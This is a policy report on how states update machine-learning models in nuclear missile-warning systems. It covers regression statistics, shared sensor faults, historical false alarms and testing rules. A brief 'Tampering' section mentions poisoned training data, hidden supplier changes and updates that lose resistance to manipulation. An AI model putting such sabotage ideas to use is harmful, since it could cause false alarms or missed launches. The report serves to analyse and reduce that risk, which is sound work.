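# International talks on how states update AI models in nuclear warning systems

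## How nuclear warning systems work and where AI models enter them

A nuclear warning system is the satellites, radars, computers and people that detect a possible missile attack and report it to a country's leaders. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China is building up its own. Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the facilities, equipment, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and give orders to nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone.

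Armed forces have begun to use machine-learning models in nuclear warning systems. These models learn from examples, whereas older software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The models need updating because new missiles appear, sensors wear out and suppliers release new versions. Every update can change what the system reports as an attack. The country that would suffer the retaliation has no say in these updates and normally does not know about them. This is the reason for considering talks between states on how they update the models.

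### The path of a launch report

After a ballistic missile leaves its silo, infrared sensors on satellites can detect the heat from its engines during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight. The satellites track the early flight and send the trajectory to a command centre, and radars on the ground or in the air pick up the missile in the later phases (Anand, Arias and colleagues, *Preemptive Discussions*, 2021). A state without good satellites may have to rely on radar alone and so learn of the launch later.

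In the United States, a satellite detection triggers an alert at NORAD, the American-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes how analysts there check that the detection is genuine, look for radar confirmation, and validate the calculated trajectory and target. They quickly alert military and political leaders only if they believe the threat is real.

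Computers do a lot of processing before any analyst sees the data. The large American warning radars must track many objects at once, tell one type of vehicle from another and calculate launch and impact points, with trained staff as the final check. Other software matches satellite and radar data to the same object and combines them into one picture. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still describes the American arrangement as semi-automated detection with human interpretation. In 2020, however, the general then in charge of US Northern Command told Congress that, for missile detection, a person should supervise the machine without having to approve each step, because machines are faster.

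Hruby and Miller describe a Russian procedure that puts the human check in a different place from the American one. An automated warning goes to the leadership, while the duty operator reports over a separate channel that the machine has issued it and can argue for blocking it as a suspected error. This suggests that a software error would reach the leadership more directly in Moscow than in Washington, although the inference rests on a brief description that is now five years old. The difference matters for talks because the same promise about "human review" could mean different things in the two systems.

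All of this has to happen within the missile's flight time. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps ten to fifteen minutes. Satellites detect the launch during the boost phase, which lasts about three to five minutes for a large missile. Radar can confirm it only after the missile rises above the radar's horizon, and how long that takes depends on the missile's route and the radar's location. Analysts then need time to assess the warning, and forces need time to receive and carry out an order, so the leader has only the remaining time to decide. Governments keep the exact timetable secret.

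Time matters most under launch on warning, the option of firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. This would save missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy in their silos, but leaders would have only the sensor data as evidence, because nothing would have exploded yet. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes that timelines may then shrink to "mere minutes", whereas in other situations leaders could deliberate for days or weeks. Hypersonic weapons leave even less time, since ground radars detect them later in flight.

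The strongest case for machine learning in nuclear warning is that detecting and matching signals faster gives leaders more time to think. Hruby and Miller add that the extra speed must not reduce accuracy.

### False alarms, missed launches and the second sensor

A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm, or false positive) or by failing to report one that is (a missed launch, or false negative). With given sensors and software, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A detection program typically gives each object a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the program detect fainter launches, but also causes more false alarms from sunlit clouds.

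The usual defence against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar. A reflection that sets off an infrared camera should not affect a radar. If each sensor gave a false report in one case out of a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong together in one case out of a million. However, requiring both sensors delays confirmation until the radar detects the attack. A miss by either sensor also prevents confirmation, so the chance of missing a real launch is nearly the sum of the two separate chances.

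The multiplication also holds only if the errors are independent. A single model that processes both streams, or two models trained on the same faulty simulation, could introduce a common cause of error that the hardware was meant to exclude. The second confirmation would then be worth much less, even though the satellites and radars remained as different as before.

*Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force account, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real one. That is about five real events a month. The false alarms are mostly a nuisance to operators and very far from prompting a call to the president. But operators would have to distinguish a real attack from them, and the most concrete American use of machine learning in missile warning was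 designed to reduce their number.

### Machine learning in American warning systems

In January 2024 the trade outlet C4ISRNET reported that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software named False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American constellation of warning satellites. The software uses features such as speed, motion and altitude to sort tracks, the paths that the system plots for detected objects, into probably real and probably false. According to Sodders, it cut false tracks by 80 percent in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, without discarding any real events.

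An 80 percent cut would leave about 240 false tracks for each real one, a large relief for operators. The finding that no real tracks were missed is harder to judge, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If the trial had the same mix as daily operations, it included only about 83. By a standard statistical rule, no misses in 83 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.6 percent. The developers may well have added many more real launches to the sample, which would make the result much stronger.

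The two accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rates as false. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", but John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the system would still show doubtful objects to the operator, who would decide. Hiding tracks carries very different risks from labeling them, and a small software change can turn a filter that labels tracks into one that hides them.

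It is unclear whether the software is in service. Sodders expected acceptance by early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported a plan to start operational use that year. There seems to be no public confirmation that this happened, and in November 2026 Agahi still wrote of the benefits the software would bring "if successful".

There is better evidence for a larger program, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE, which processes data from warning satellites. Space Operations Command, then the part of the Space Force that ran the satellites, accepted FORGE's new processing software into service on 23 September 2025. The developer, SciTec (2025), states that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this makes the system much more sensitive. The military announcements confirm the acceptance but do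 not mention AI, so SciTec is the only source for the claim, and "throughout the stack" could mean anything from a neural network that classifies launches to a modest statistical filter. Stengel had pointed out in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks.

SciTec and the military agree that they built FORGE for frequent change, which is the more important fact about it for talks about updates. Space Operations Command describes continuous delivery of new capabilities and rapid deployment of updates, and SciTec promised four more major deliveries within 24 months, with smaller improvements in between.

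In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, went further by inviting companies to propose a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. This software would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, ideally two. DIU wants the software to update, in real time, its models of how foreign weapons perform, and favours bids that offer automated retraining and deployment. The alerts should support workflows in which an analyst is in the loop, a human supervises, or the process is fully automated. Peck (2026) covered the plan on 11 September in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, and proposals were due on 24 September. The call is for a prototype and does not mention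 nuclear warning, but a tool that characterises missile threats within seconds could end up supplying data to nuclear warning systems.

Research tools are even further from operational use. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a dashboard for infrared satellite data that includes a classifier, a filter for false data and a comparison with past tracks. Its developers trained it on synthetic data and tested it with six Space Force operators. Other uses are still only proposals. For example, Agahi suggests that AI could recognise when a faulty sensor has caused a warning.

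This record appears to conflict with Shanahan's statement in September 2025 that there is no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. SciTec's software entered the missile-warning system that same month. The disagreement is probably about definitions. Anand and colleagues note that warning systems have used AI in a broad sense for decades, and Shanahan himself expects AI to influence nuclear decisions through neighbouring sensors and intelligence systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. A country whose warning software contains trained models may therefore truthfully answer no when negotiators begin by asking whether it has "AI in NC3".

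### China and Russia

The evidence on China consists mainly of research and outside assessments. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Saalman (2026) cites reports of a growing network of warning satellites and radars. She finds that a state missile company, the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, began work as early as 2015 on combining data from several radars and on recognising targets with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders. This work shows interest in using trained models to help decide what counts as an attack, but it does not establish that any Chinese warning centre does so today. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government listed strategic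 early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it wants for its nuclear force.

The public evidence on Russia is thinner and older. Hruby and Miller reported in 2021 that the details of Russian data processing were unknown. They quote the researcher Petr Topychkanov as saying that Soviet and Russian early warning had long made wide use of autonomy without replacing the human in the loop. But autonomy can mean fixed rules in old code, so his remark does not settle whether Russian warning systems use machine learning, and negotiators should treat that as an open question.

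### What counts as a model update

A machine-learning model uses weights, which are internal numbers set by training, to turn an input, such as a series of infrared measurements, into an output, such as a score for "missile". A model update here means any change that can alter a model's output in service, even if its weights stay the same. The definition is this broad because any such change could cause the same event to produce a different report, which matters to the leader who receives the warning. The effects in the table are hypothetical examples.

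| What changes | How the output could shift |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | Retraining on a new missile also moves the scores of older ones |
| Training data | Engineers relabel a batch of old tracks as false, and the next version discounts similar tracks |
| Alarm threshold | The alert level drops from 0.9 to 0.8, and more tracks reach the operator |
| Input processing | A new filter removes glare from the image, and a faint exhaust plume with it |
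| Surrounding software | A faster tracking program hands the model shorter tracks than it was trained on |
| Supplier version | A contractor replaces a component, and the buyer sees only a new version number |

A state could keep a promise not to retrain its model during a crisis and still change what triggers an alarm by adjusting the alarm threshold.

Several of these changes already have counterparts in American practice. Stengel explained that when a country brings out a new weapon, Northrop Grumman has to add it to the training scenarios. Space Daily's *Space Operations Command Takes Over Control of Space Based Infrared System* describes a change to surrounding software, a release called SBR 23-1 that modernised the computing environment of the SBIRS ground stations. FORGE has many suppliers. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, lists among its components SciTec's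 processing applications, a framework developed with Raytheon, and commercial and open-source software. Sensors change as well. Albon (2026) reported in October, in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era warning constellation. It is now preparing to field a new architecture. A model trained on one generation of sensors will need new input processing or new training for the next.

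It also matters whether a model stays fixed between releases. A fixed model's weights change only when someone installs a new version, so engineers can test the exact version that will be used, and officials can say when it changed. A model that keeps learning in service adjusts its weights as data arrive, so within days it may differ slightly from the version that was tested, perhaps without anyone deciding to change it. Shanahan sees no evidence that any military has fielded a truly self-learning system. However, Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* names continuous learning from flight and sensor data as an aim for its next missile interceptor, which is a weapon and not a warning system. Automated retraining of the kind DIU favours falls between the two approaches, since it still produces separate versions but could produce them faster than people can examine them.

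### The rival's interest

If an update makes country A's system more likely to mistake a harmless event for an attack by country B, A may destroy B's cities in mistaken retaliation. B therefore has good reason to want A's engineers to be careful, even though it would be glad to see A's radars fail in a war. Suspicion alone can also do harm, because a state that believes its rival is rushing untested software into service may put its own forces on higher alert.

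Confidence-building measures are a natural way to address worries about updates to AI warning models. These are steps, often voluntary, that reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting their weapons. A likely obstacle is that states protect their sources and methods, the sensors, data and techniques they use to gather intelligence, so that others cannot evade or deceive them. If a state fully explained why it changed a warning model, an adversary could learn which launches the model had been missing.

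No official talks on how states update these models appear to be on the public record. The nearest commitment is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the software that officials would use to judge whether an attack is under way.

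## How an update can make a warning system worse

Engineers normally release a new version of a model because it did better than the old one in tests, but the update can still make a nuclear warning system more dangerous. The errors that matter most are too rare to show up in an ordinary test, and a new version with a better average score can still miss launches that the old one caught.

### Errors too rare for the test

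A hypothetical model screens 2 million harmless infrared events a year, such as sunlit clouds, gas flares and forest fires. The old version raises a false alarm once per million events, or twice a year. An update increases the rate to four per million, or eight a year.

Before the release, the engineers run the new version on an archive of 100,000 harmless events. At four false alarms per million events, they should expect 0.4. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^−0.4, or about 67 percent. The old version would pass the same test about 90 percent of the time (e^−0.1). A clean result therefore does little to distinguish the old version from one that raises four times as many false alarms.

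By the statisticians' rule of three, if n independent cases produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The 3 arises because, at an error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is about e^−np, which falls to 5 percent when np ≈ 3. The same rule produced the limit of 3.6 percent for the 83 real tracks in the trial of the American filter. To show a false-alarm rate below one per million, the engineers need about 3 million harmless events without a false alarm, which this system takes a year and a half to record.

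A model has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A version with a true error rate of exactly one per million would get through 3 million cases without an error only 5 percent of the time. A version with a tenth of that rate would pass about 74 percent of the time. The cases must also be independent. A hundred satellite images of one sunlit cloud count for little more than a single case. If the engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same archive, the result no longer shows how well the model will do on new events.

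Missed launches are even harder to test for because real launches are scarce. The Space Force puts the number of real missile events at about five a month, so the American system would take more than 160 years to collect 10,000. Most test launches must therefore come from simulations, and none can come from an actual nuclear attack. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about AI that supports decisions in a nuclear crisis, because there have been few crises to train it on.

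Duty officers could probably handle six more false alarms a year if they came evenly, because they already have a lot of practice. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, records 78 conferences in 1979 at which officers evaluated detections that might have threatened North America, as well as 1,544 routine conferences. But errors from a single update are likely to share a cause, such as a particular angle of the sun, and so to come in clusters. A cluster during a crisis would be much more dangerous than the same number of false alarms spread through the year.

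### New mistakes behind a better average

Suppose next that the engineers test both versions on 10,000 launches. The old version misses 100 and the new one misses 80, so the miss rate falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. These are again invented numbers, and this is how they could break down:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version detects | 9,840 | 60 |
| Old version misses | 80 | 20 |

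The update correctly handles 80 launches that the old version got wrong, but it also introduces 60 regressions, which are launches that only the old version handled correctly. The update is probably worth having if the regressions are spread across every type of missile, but if they are all launches of one submarine missile, the country may have lost much of its warning against that missile. The totals would be the same either way, so the engineers have to compare the two versions launch by launch.

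Image-classification researchers call these cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two neural networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. Both labelled 78.3 percent of the test photographs correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4 percent. If gains and losses balance, about 5.2 percent of the photographs would go from right to wrong when one network replaced the other, with no change in overall accuracy. Moving to a larger network cut the error rate from 30.2 to 25.9 percent, but 4.9 percent of the photographs still went from right to wrong.

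Yan and colleagues also trained a new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the photographs that the old one got right. For two networks of the same design, this cut regressions from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of the photographs and barely changed the error rate. But the only sure way to avoid all regressions is to keep the old model, which will still miss whatever it missed before.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest experiment to adding a new missile to a warning model. The researchers trained a classifier on some of the categories in a photograph collection, then trained a new version on all of them. In the new version, 9.2 percent of the test images from the original categories went from right to wrong on the ImageNet collection, and 14 percent did on CIFAR-100. The researchers attribute this to new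 categories crowding the old ones, which leaves less room between categories, so a slight shift in a boundary can turn even a confident correct answer into an error. Their training method, which protects those margins, reduced the regressions to about 6 percent on ImageNet and 9 percent on CIFAR-100. A missile classifier would have far fewer categories than ImageNet, and the percentages may not carry over to it, but the crowding could still occur.

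Much more capable models have the same weakness. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query, and compared their grades with human ones. The regression rate was 2.3 percent between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but 28 percent between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points in the second pair, so the 28 percent must be a share of all grades, which is nearly half of the grades the older model got right.

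The same replacement improved accuracy when the researchers used different instructions that broke the grading into separate questions. The effect of an update thus depends on the software around the model, and a supplier's test results may not hold in the buyer's system. Returning to an older model can also do damage. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7 percent, while moving back had a rate of 21.8 percent, because the newer version was much better overall. A warning centre that rolls back an update in a hurry may lose detections it has come to rely on.

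Predicting which cases will regress would help engineers. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested possible predictors, such as the model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' outputs, on six language model updates. The test questions covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming. No predictor was best for every task or every update.

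On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence identified regressions well among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without that knowledge, the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. A warning centre facing a live detection does not know the right answer, so it could not rely on a low confidence score to expose a regression.

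Changing one component can also cause an unchanged component to fail. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes a test in which newer search models replaced the keyword search that supplied passages to a question-answering model. When the new search missed a relevant passage that the old one had found, the final answer went from right to wrong in 15 to 21 percent of cases. In most of the other cases, the answer had already been wrong. Of the 79 answers that had been right, 76 became wrong. Similarly, if a new tracking program in a warning system discarded a faint exhaust plume, the unchanged classifier would never receive it.

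### Operators who know the old version

People who work with a model learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues measured this effect with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and asking for the true answer earned nothing. Always accepting the advice also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects the program got wrong, such as blue squares.

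Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. When the update narrowed the old failures, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, the teams earned more. When it introduced new failures, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had not been updated, at least until the workers had learned its new weaknesses.

The game gave the workers a result after every round, which helped them relearn. Operators of a warning system get similar practice with ordinary launches and false tracks, but they have never had any with a nuclear attack. They may also not know that they need to relearn anything. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that a user's understanding of a system can still be based on an earlier version after retraining, and also after a change to the interface or oversight procedures.

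*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it perform worse. Shanahan expects such automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, to be strongest in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress. None of these experiments involved warning officers, who are trained much more thoroughly than people paid to play an online game. Still, a human check is less reliable than it appears if the officer's experience is with the version before the update.

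### When two sensors share a fault

Dual phenomenology should protect against many of these errors, as long as the two sensors fail independently. Suppose that an infrared system and a radar system each raise eight false alarms a year, and that every alarm lasts ten minutes. Two alarms overlap if one begins less than ten minutes before or after the other, a window of 20 minutes. The expected number of overlaps per year is

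8 × 8 × 20 minutes ÷ 525,960 minutes = 0.0024,

or about one in 410 years. If each system raised only two false alarms a year, the answer would be one in about 6,600 years. An update that quadruples the false alarms of both systems therefore makes a false confirmation 16 times as frequent.

A shared component does more damage. If an update gave both systems the same program for estimating trajectories, and 1 percent of one system's false alarms then appeared in both, there would be 0.08 false confirmations a year, or one every 12.5 years. That is about 33 times the rate from chance alone. Each system would still raise eight false alarms a year, so engineers who tested them separately would find nothing wrong.

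Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest a way to judge how an update affects the risk of war. They want states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example one in 10 million per year, and to calculate the actual probability with event trees, a method from the regulation of civil nuclear reactors. An event tree starts with a fault and multiplies its probability by the probability that each later safeguard fails.

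In the example above, if a false confirmation occurs once in 410 years, the remaining safeguards could fail in no more than about one case in 24,000. With the shared program, the limit becomes about one in 800,000. No warning centre has had enough false confirmations to demonstrate either figure, and Saltini and Pan concede that states may find it impossible to quantify the risk with confidence. The comparison still shows how much more reliable the people who make the last checks would have to be with the shared program, even though they would be looking at a report that two systems appeared to confirm.

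### Four real failures

There seems to be no public record of a nuclear false alarm caused by an update to a machine-learning model. The best-known Cold War false alarms had other causes, and only one of the four failures below was, strictly speaking, an update failure.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a mass missile attack on North America. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, someone had inadvertently fed a test scenario into the computers that processed live warnings. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* also traces the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. The fault lay in testing software on the live system, a practice NORAD later ended, and the record does not point to a faulty new program.

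The 1979 alarm came two months after the Air Force had accepted a new computer system that GAO called deficient, though GAO did not blame the new computers for the alarm. The danger came from testing that was supposed to make changes safe. NORAD's staff knew that changes could produce strange readings, and Hart and Goldwater mention that officers held routine conferences when someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might do so.

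**The 1980 chip failure.** At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless had bomber crews start their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

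The cause was a faulty chip in a device that prepared messages for transmission. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check its lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Declassified notes published by the National Security Archive mention sudden counts such as 200 and 2,000 missiles. On 6 June NORAD ran the same configuration again to find the fault, and the bomber crews had to start their engines a second time.

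The chip that failed in this case had not been updated. GAO later put its price at 46 cents. Its failure caused an alarm because of the system's design: the test messages looked like attack warnings, the software did not check them properly before sending them, and NORAD could not see what it was sending.

Hart and Goldwater explain that the officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the reported numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A bad model update might remove all of these clues. If the model misreads the sensor data at an early stage, every command post could receive the same false report, and a model trained on realistic attacks could well make that report plausible.

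Disagreement between command posts could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. If one centre has installed an update and another has not, the two may report the same launch differently, and officers who remember the 1980 false alarms might take the difference as proof of an error. This concern has some historical basis, since GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers in 1980 could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

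On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that American intercontinental missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds registered as rocket exhaust. Su and colleagues attribute the alarm to a malfunction of a partly automated system, and use it to illustrate the danger of relying on immature or inadequately tested systems.

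The public account of this case relies largely on later recollections, with no official investigations like the American ones, so any verdict is less certain. The design appears to have been at fault, since the system could not reliably tell reflected sunlight from a launch. No update is known to have set off the alarm. But Oko had entered service before its operators had seen enough combinations of sun, cloud and orbit, and a new version of an AI model can likewise enter service before its operators have seen it work in enough conditions.

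On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small configuration file that told its software which suspicious behaviour to look for. The software runs deep inside Windows, and the update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world.

CrowdStrike found that the new file relied on 21 input values, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so earlier tests had not exposed the mismatch. An error in the company's checking software let the new file through, and the company released it widely without first trying it on a small group of customers.

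The CrowdStrike failure was caused by an update, although it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons or machine learning. CrowdStrike had treated the file as routine content and checked it less thoroughly than a new version of the program. A changed alarm threshold or a batch of relabelled tracks could enter a warning system after similarly light checks. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, more than twice the flight time of a missile between Russia and the United States, and staff still had to repair many of the computers by hand. A backup computer that received the same file would not have helped.

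### Tampering

All the failures described so far were accidents, but an update is also an opportunity for sabotage because it brings new data and code into an otherwise closed system. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew an AI system's output, and that people might not notice because the system is opaque. A supplier's component could also carry a hidden change. A saboteur might want the model to miss certain launches or raise false alarms.

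An update can also make a warning system easier to deceive, even if no one has sabotaged the update. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a kind of regression in which a new version of a model loses the old version's resistance to deliberate manipulation. The new version may be just as accurate on ordinary data, so a standard test would not reveal the loss.

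An ordinary regression can look like sabotage from the outside. If a government discovers in a crisis that its newest model fails to detect one type of missile, its engineers may need weeks to find out whether they made a mistake. Meanwhile, its leaders may suspect the country that owns the missile of sabotage.

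## What disciplined updating requires inside one country

No nuclear-armed state seems to have published a procedure for updating the AI models in its warning system. Update discipline means fixed rules on who may change a model, when and after which tests, and on how engineers record and reverse the change. A state can borrow such rules from related fields, especially from NORAD's reforms after its false alarms, the US Air Force's certification of nuclear weapon software, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and US rules for medical devices that contain AI.

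### The nearest existing rules

Only NORAD's reforms dealt with missile warning itself. After a test scenario entered the live computers in November 1979, the Air Force set up a separate test facility in Colorado Springs for $16 million. GAO described it as a place where engineers could develop software and test it under stress on the functional equivalent of the live system. The facility began operating on 29 September 1980, after both June alarms. NORAD also gave its line-check messages a different format from attack warnings, added a display of what it was sending to other command posts, and required its commander to release all outgoing warnings. These changes addressed known faults, but other false events continued, as the head of GAO told Congress five years later (Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

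The most detailed rules on software changes are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual amended in 2022. It covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. Missile warning is not on this list. The manual also covers software that exchanges data with listed software, but a model that only informs people would apparently fall outside it.

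A neural network would have trouble passing anyway, because the manual calls for source code that an auditor can easily understand. But its ban on software that can modify its own instructions might not stop a model that keeps learning in service, since learning changes the model's weights, not its instructions. The Air Force has been rewriting the manual. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, reported that more than 80 specialists had met for three days to work on it and that the new version was due in 2025. Anyone who cites the 2022 text should check whether it is still in force.

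The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. After a change to such a weapon, engineers must run regression tests to confirm that its critical safety features still work. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be retested. The directive does not cover a model that only reports launches, because that model is not a weapon, but the directive could apply to an interceptor that uses the same tracking data.

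The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most useful model for frequent updates. A manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA has no authority over nuclear warning systems, and a device manufacturer has an advantage over a warning centre, because doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right.

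### Recording the baseline and classifying the change

An update procedure starts with a baseline, the approved and recorded version that engineers compare every change against. At a minimum, they need an inventory of weights, thresholds, input filters and software versions. They can also keep a complete working copy. This costs more and gives a spy more to steal, but it lets them see how the old version would have handled a new event.

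An inventory can be wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, after the 1980 alarms the Air Force checked more than 400 circuits in NORAD's system, with over 3,000 wires, and had to correct both the wiring and the documentation. A model's inventory might similarly miss a threshold that someone adjusted on site and never wrote down. Engineers can detect such a change by replaying reference events and comparing the outputs with the recorded ones, and they should do so before every update.

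The next step is to classify the change by risk, which determines how much testing it gets. It is safer to base this on whether the change could affect if, when or how an alarm reaches the leadership. Sorting by type, with new weights as major and a new threshold as minor, is quicker but can miss dangerous changes. CrowdStrike's faulty file was dangerous because the company treated it as routine.

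The Air Force manual sorts changes by their possible effect. Independent examiners check software that can alter an arming or launch signal, including for sabotage. Developers may do their own regression testing only if they don't change the nuclear code and the Air Force Safety Center considers their changes unlikely to affect it. The manual counts configuration and data files as software. Even rebuilding unchanged nuclear code requires a new regression test.

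Developers have a reason to call a change minor, so someone else should decide whether it is, as the Safety Center does. The Center can also require a full examination of unchanged nuclear code if enough has changed around it. If engineers keep tracing regressions to changes they had classified as minor, the classification is too lenient.

A tool can also become riskier without an update. Shanahan warns that decision-makers may not know that AI in a neighbouring system is influencing how they understand events. For such cases, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 60 specialists, includes a proposal to require a new review, new tests and fresh policy approval before a support tool takes on a more sensitive function.

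### Pass criteria and tests

Engineers should write down what counts as a pass before they see any results, or they may be tempted to explain away a failure. A single average can hide regressions, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Banning all regressions would block almost every update, so one compromise is to list the launches that no new version may miss and allow a small number of regressions elsewhere.

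If each update may raise the share of launches missed by 0.1 percentage points, ten updates can raise it by one percentage point even though each passes the test. Each new version therefore has to meet a limit against the original baseline as well as against its predecessor.

US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, distinguishes yearly from lifetime degradation in its rules for testing nuclear weapons. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes these rules from a partly redacted instruction. The armed services must run enough tests each year to detect a specified loss of reliability or accuracy at a specified confidence level. For one radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, 99 percent connectivity is fully satisfactory and less than 96 percent is unacceptable. The instruction covers weapons and the orders to launch them, and does not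 appear to set such limits for warning models.

Exceptions can undermine pass criteria. The Air Force manual discourages programs from submitting a version with a known safety fault and a promise to fix it in the next one. Records of limits being changed after a test, or of a growing number of waivers, suggest that the criteria no longer constrain anyone.

The regression test needs a sealed archive of past events that the developers have never seen. A fixed archive lets engineers compare versions over many years, but developers gradually learn what is in it. New events avoid this problem but make versions harder to compare, so the testers could keep a fixed core and add new cases every year.

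They also have to decide how much to tell developers about a failure. The Air Force's independent testers withhold their procedures, and their fault reports are not supposed to reveal which test found the fault. This gives developers less information for repairing the model, but it prevents them from tailoring it to the test. If details of the archive leak, scores on it will probably keep rising while results on new events do not improve.

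Testers have to simulate the launches that the archive lacks. The contractor that simulated the training data can do this cheaply, but the test would then repeat any mistake the contractor made about an enemy missile. A second team with its own simulator would cost more but might catch the mistake. If a model does much better on simulated launches than on real test launches, it may have learned to recognise features of the simulation.

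Some scenarios should be confusing, such as a real attack that follows stray data. The final tests should run on the same kind of hardware as the live system or on a proven equivalent, as the Air Force manual requires for its independent examinations.

### Shadow running and outside approval

In shadow running, the new version receives live data alongside the old one but cannot raise alarms. The data should enter through a one-way link, because output from the trial could otherwise reach the live displays and cause an accident like the one in 1979.

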